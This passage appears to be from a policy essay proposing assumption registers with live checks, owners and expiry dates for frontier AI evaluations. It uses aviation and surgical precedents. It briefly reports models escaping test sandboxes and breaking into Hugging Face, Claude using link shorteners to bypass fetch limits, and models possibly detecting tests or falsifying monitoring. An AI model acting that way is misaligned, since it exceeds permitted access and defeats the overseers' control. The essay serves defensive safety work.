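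Leveson has listed such assumptions for TCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are about to collide. One is that all nearby aircraft have working transponders, and another is that the other aircraft won't make a sudden manoeuvre that defeats the escape. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided because one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend when TCAS was telling them to climb. In July 2002, a crew over Überlingen in Germany did the same thing, and the collision killed 71 people. The near miss was a good signpost, but regulators didn't clearly give TCAS priority in the international rules until November 2003.

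For AI, the most developed proposal is *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues. Most industries write a safety case before a product goes into use and seldom revise it. Cârlan and colleagues propose software that links each claim in the safety case to measurements of the system, a practice they take from self-driving cars. If a measurement crosses a set limit, the software identifies the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to revise them. The researchers demonstrated this on the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues but not on a model in use, so they showed how the links could work but not whether they would prevent harm.

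### Do such records prevent failures?

There is very little direct evidence that assumption registers improve safety. Ariane 5 and Überlingen show that false assumptions can cause disasters, but nobody can count the disasters that a good record prevented. There appears to be no controlled study of assumption registers in any industry. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases, a much more common tool, explained how to write them or gave opinions, without measuring whether they worked.

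Surgical checklists are roughly comparable to an assumption register, and researchers have studied whether they reduce deaths. Staff use them to confirm facts such as the patient's identity and allergies before they operate. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals after the province began requiring hospitals to report how often they used one. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance.

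The eight hospitals had volunteered and received help with introducing the checklist, and they started with a higher death rate, so they had more room to improve. Neither study had a randomised control group. Still, the comparison suggests that a register required by law could do much less than one that a team wants and uses. This is also a reason to try registers at a few companies before making them a legal requirement.

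### One entry in full

This is what an entry might contain for the assumption that failed at Anthropic and Irregular, that the test network has no internet access.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No program with the model's permissions can exchange data with a machine outside the test network |
| Claims that depend on it | "The model solved 40% of the hacking tasks without internet access"; "Testing without safeguards can't harm outsiders" |
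| Evidence | The current firewall settings; the log of the automatic check; a report by a security engineer who spent two days trying to get out |
| Owner | A named engineer at the developer and a named counterpart at the company that built the test, either of whom can stop all runs |
| Automatic check | Before each run and every minute during it, a small program on the test machine tries to reach an outside server by every known route; a separate device blocks and records outgoing traffic |
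| If the check fails | All runs stop without waiting for a decision; the owner marks every score since the check last passed as unconfirmed and alerts whoever is responsible for the dependent claims |
| Triggers for a full review | A change to the network; a new internal service; a model with a much higher hacking score; a similar failure at another company |
| Expiry | 30 days after the engineer's report, or when testing starts on a new model, whichever comes first |

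The evidence deliberately excludes the instruction telling the model it has no internet access, because that instruction shows the owner only what the person who wrote the prompt believed.

The automatic check has two parts because either could fail alone. The small program can find an open route before the model does, but only if its author thought of that route. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Those limits would have passed a check that tried only the full web address. The separate device looks for traffic leaving the network, so it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the route.

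A model might find a monitoring program on the test machine, conclude that it is in a test, and behave differently. If it took control of the machine, it could also make the program report that everything was fine. Monitoring should therefore run on a separate device outside the model's reach. The device should block traffic as well as record it, because a model can do harm by sending a lot of data between checks, even if they run every minute.

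The owner also has to test the check. If it never raises an alarm, the network could be closed or the check could be broken. Once a week, the owner could open a route to a harmless server in a copy of the environment and confirm that the runs stop.

### Would it have caught the failures of 2026?

| Failure | A bare list of assumptions | An entry with a live check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and Irregular's open connection | Would have repeated the false belief | Would probably have found the connection before the first run |
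| AISI's deliberate connection | Would have recorded the connection correctly, but perhaps not what AISI expected models to do with it | A network check would have found nothing wrong; an expiry date would have prompted AISI to reconsider |
| OpenAI's escapes | Would have described the environment as isolated | Might have missed the route, but could have detected the traffic |
| Anthropic's contractor exchanges | Would have stated that the classifiers covered everyone | Would have shown about 400,000 unchecked exchanges a day |

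The case for live checks is strongest where the fault was simple. In Irregular's tests, the connection was open and nobody was hiding it, so a one-line program could have found it. Finding the contractor gap required only comparing two totals.

At AISI, a judgement made for weaker models had gone out of date. A register entry that expired with each new model would have made someone reconsider the judgement before Mythos 5 started. They might still have renewed it, because models had used the connection before without known harm.

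OpenAI's case is the one where it is hardest to argue that a register would have helped. Its monitoring had raised an alert two weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face, but staff saw no need to stop the run. A better check would have helped little unless a failure stopped the runs automatically, or the check's owner had the authority to stop them and was willing to use it.

All of this benefits from hindsight, since it is easy to write a good entry for an assumption after it has failed. Before July, a team at Anthropic might have written "the test machines are isolated" and listed the firewall settings as the way to check it. Those settings could have matched the plan even if the plan rested on a misunderstanding between the two companies.

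### Registers can turn into paperwork

In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

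An AI company under pressure to release a model could fill in a register the same way. Automatic checks make this harder because they produce dated results that nobody can write from memory. But they work only for some assumptions. A program can check whether a network is closed or a classifier is running, but not whether biology students are a good stand-in for terrorists. Entries like the last one would depend on judgement and would be the easiest to fill with stock phrases.

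Auditors could sample these entries and ask each owner what evidence would change their mind. They could also count how often entries fail. If a company with 100 entries had no failures in a year of rapid change, its checks would probably be too weak.

### What attackers could learn

A register is partly a list of a developer's weak points. An attacker who read in it that a filter doesn't yet cover one group of customers would know which accounts to steal.

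Developers already have rules for handling this kind of information. SB 53 lets them remove details from public documents to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe what kind of detail they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic has a similar rule for its Risk Reports, and any outside reviewer must judge whether the redactions are reasonable. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities.

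A developer could publish each assumption, the date of its last check and the result, but show the method only to auditors. It could delay reporting a failure until it had fixed the problem, up to a set limit such as 30 days. Attackers would learn little that they could still use. But the public would have to trust the auditors on the details, and most developers don't yet give auditors the access they would need.

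This objection also applies less to test conditions than to safeguards, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test allowed two hours per attempt.

### Assumptions nobody thinks of

A register can't contain an assumption that nobody has noticed. For example, AISI apparently hadn't thought of telling models with alignment training not to deceive strangers. A long list may also make people less alert to what is missing.

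Two teams can estimate how much they are missing by making their lists separately. Suppose team A finds 30 important assumptions, team B finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the assumptions that A missed, its 24 are also about 60% of the total, which would be

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

One team found 30 assumptions and the other found 24, with 18 in common, so together they found 36. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, which means about four are still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the teams think independently. If both trained at the same company, they will tend to overlook the same assumptions, and the real number missing will be higher. One team should therefore come from outside the company.

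Incidents and near misses are another source of entries. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* counts both as possible reasons to reassess a framework, and notes that the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident. Anthropic described the four kinds of behaviour in its October report as having minimal real-world impact. Each could still become an entry, such as the assumption that a model won't submit a sensitive form on a real website. This would help the next company more than the one that had the incident, if companies share their entries.

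An assumption register would not reveal a completely new kind of failure, so a developer still needs safety margins and controls that work when an assumption it never considered turns out to be false.

### Keeping up with new releases

Anthropic has found that fixed testing rules can become a burden. Its policy required a full assessment every three months until 2024, when the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped specific figures, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation, because new research could make them obsolete. A register with hundreds of entries could also become a burden.

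Decisions can also come quickly. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night, after a few days of testing, that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. That was too little time for anyone to review hundreds of assumptions by hand.

The staff time required depends on how many entries a person has to check. Suppose a developer has 200 assumptions, but only 30 would change a safety conclusion if they were false. If software can check 20 of those and a person needs two days for each of the other 10, the checks for a new release take 20 working days of staff time. A single review of DeepMind's scheming safety case took about four months of staff time. Many entries would also carry over from one model to the next. For example, a new model doesn't change how the company's filters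 count traffic.

Even short registers would produce regular failures. If the 30 assumptions each have a 2% chance of being false at any time, and are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

A developer would need to plan for this, so that staff don't learn to ignore the alarms.

A fast pace is also partly the developer's choice. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up. If a company can't check 30 assumptions before a release, that is a reason to doubt its safety claims about that release. But competitors may not wait, so careful companies would be at a disadvantage if only they kept a register.

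Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the EU model report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that is soon to be surpassed, but people may keep using the old model long after the assumptions in its report have failed.

### What should happen when an entry fails?

The most serious objection is that a developer could record a failed assumption and carry on. Most current frameworks let the company decide whether to do so. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic first promised to pause if it couldn't establish adequate protections before reaching the next level of capability. Under its current policy, most promises to delay depend on what competitors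 are doing.

Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development over an inadequate justification. For a single failed entry, this would usually be too much, and staff who feared a halt would have a strong reason not to look for failures. A graded response, agreed in advance, would be better:

- If a test condition was false, the developer marks the affected scores as unconfirmed and reruns the test.
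- If a claim depends on those scores, it withdraws or narrows the claim until it has new results.
- If a safeguard isn't running, it restricts the affected accounts until the safeguard works.
- If it can no longer support the claim that justified a release, it delays the release or applies the protections that a more dangerous model would need.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers a precedent for the last response. It requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level of hacking ability until it has specified suitable safeguards. No similar rule covers a false assumption about the tests for whether a model has reached that level.

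A register could also create a legal risk for an honest company. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that never checked its network might still argue that it reasonably believed the network was closed, but a developer with a failed check on file could not. Legislators could reduce this incentive to avoid checking by protecting companies that promptly report and fix a failure, and by treating it as unreasonable to skip a basic check.

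### A trial with planted faults

Real incidents are too rare to measure in a trial, so researchers could plant harmless faults in evaluations and measure whether teams find them before publishing results. A fault might be an open connection to a fake website, a missing tool, an older version of the model, a refusal setting left on, or a filter that skips one group of simulated users.

Teams from several developers and testing companies would each prepare an evaluation and write its report. The organisers would randomly assign each team to use its usual procedure, a written list of assumptions, or a register with live checks and named owners. All teams would get the same number of staff hours. Otherwise, the register group might do better only because it spent more time.

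If teams normally find 30% of the faults and a register raises this to 60%, a trial with about 40 evaluations per group, each containing one fault, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who haven't seen the registers should choose at least half of the faults. Otherwise, the trial would mostly measure whether teams can find faults that the registers already tell them to check for, such as an open connection.

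A second part would test whether a failed entry changes reviewers' decisions. The organisers would give the finished reports to experienced reviewers, who would decide whether to release the model, restrict it or ask for more tests. Half the reviewers would see that an important entry had failed, and the other half would see the same report without that information. If both groups made the same decisions, frameworks would need binding consequences more than they need registers.

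If a written list found no more faults than the usual procedure, that would be a strong reason not to require one by law. If live checks found twice as many faults with few false alarms, frameworks should require them at least for networks, safeguards and model versions, which software can check easily. The trial would be less informative about judgements such as who the likely attackers are, because nobody can plant a fault in an assumption without knowing the right answer.
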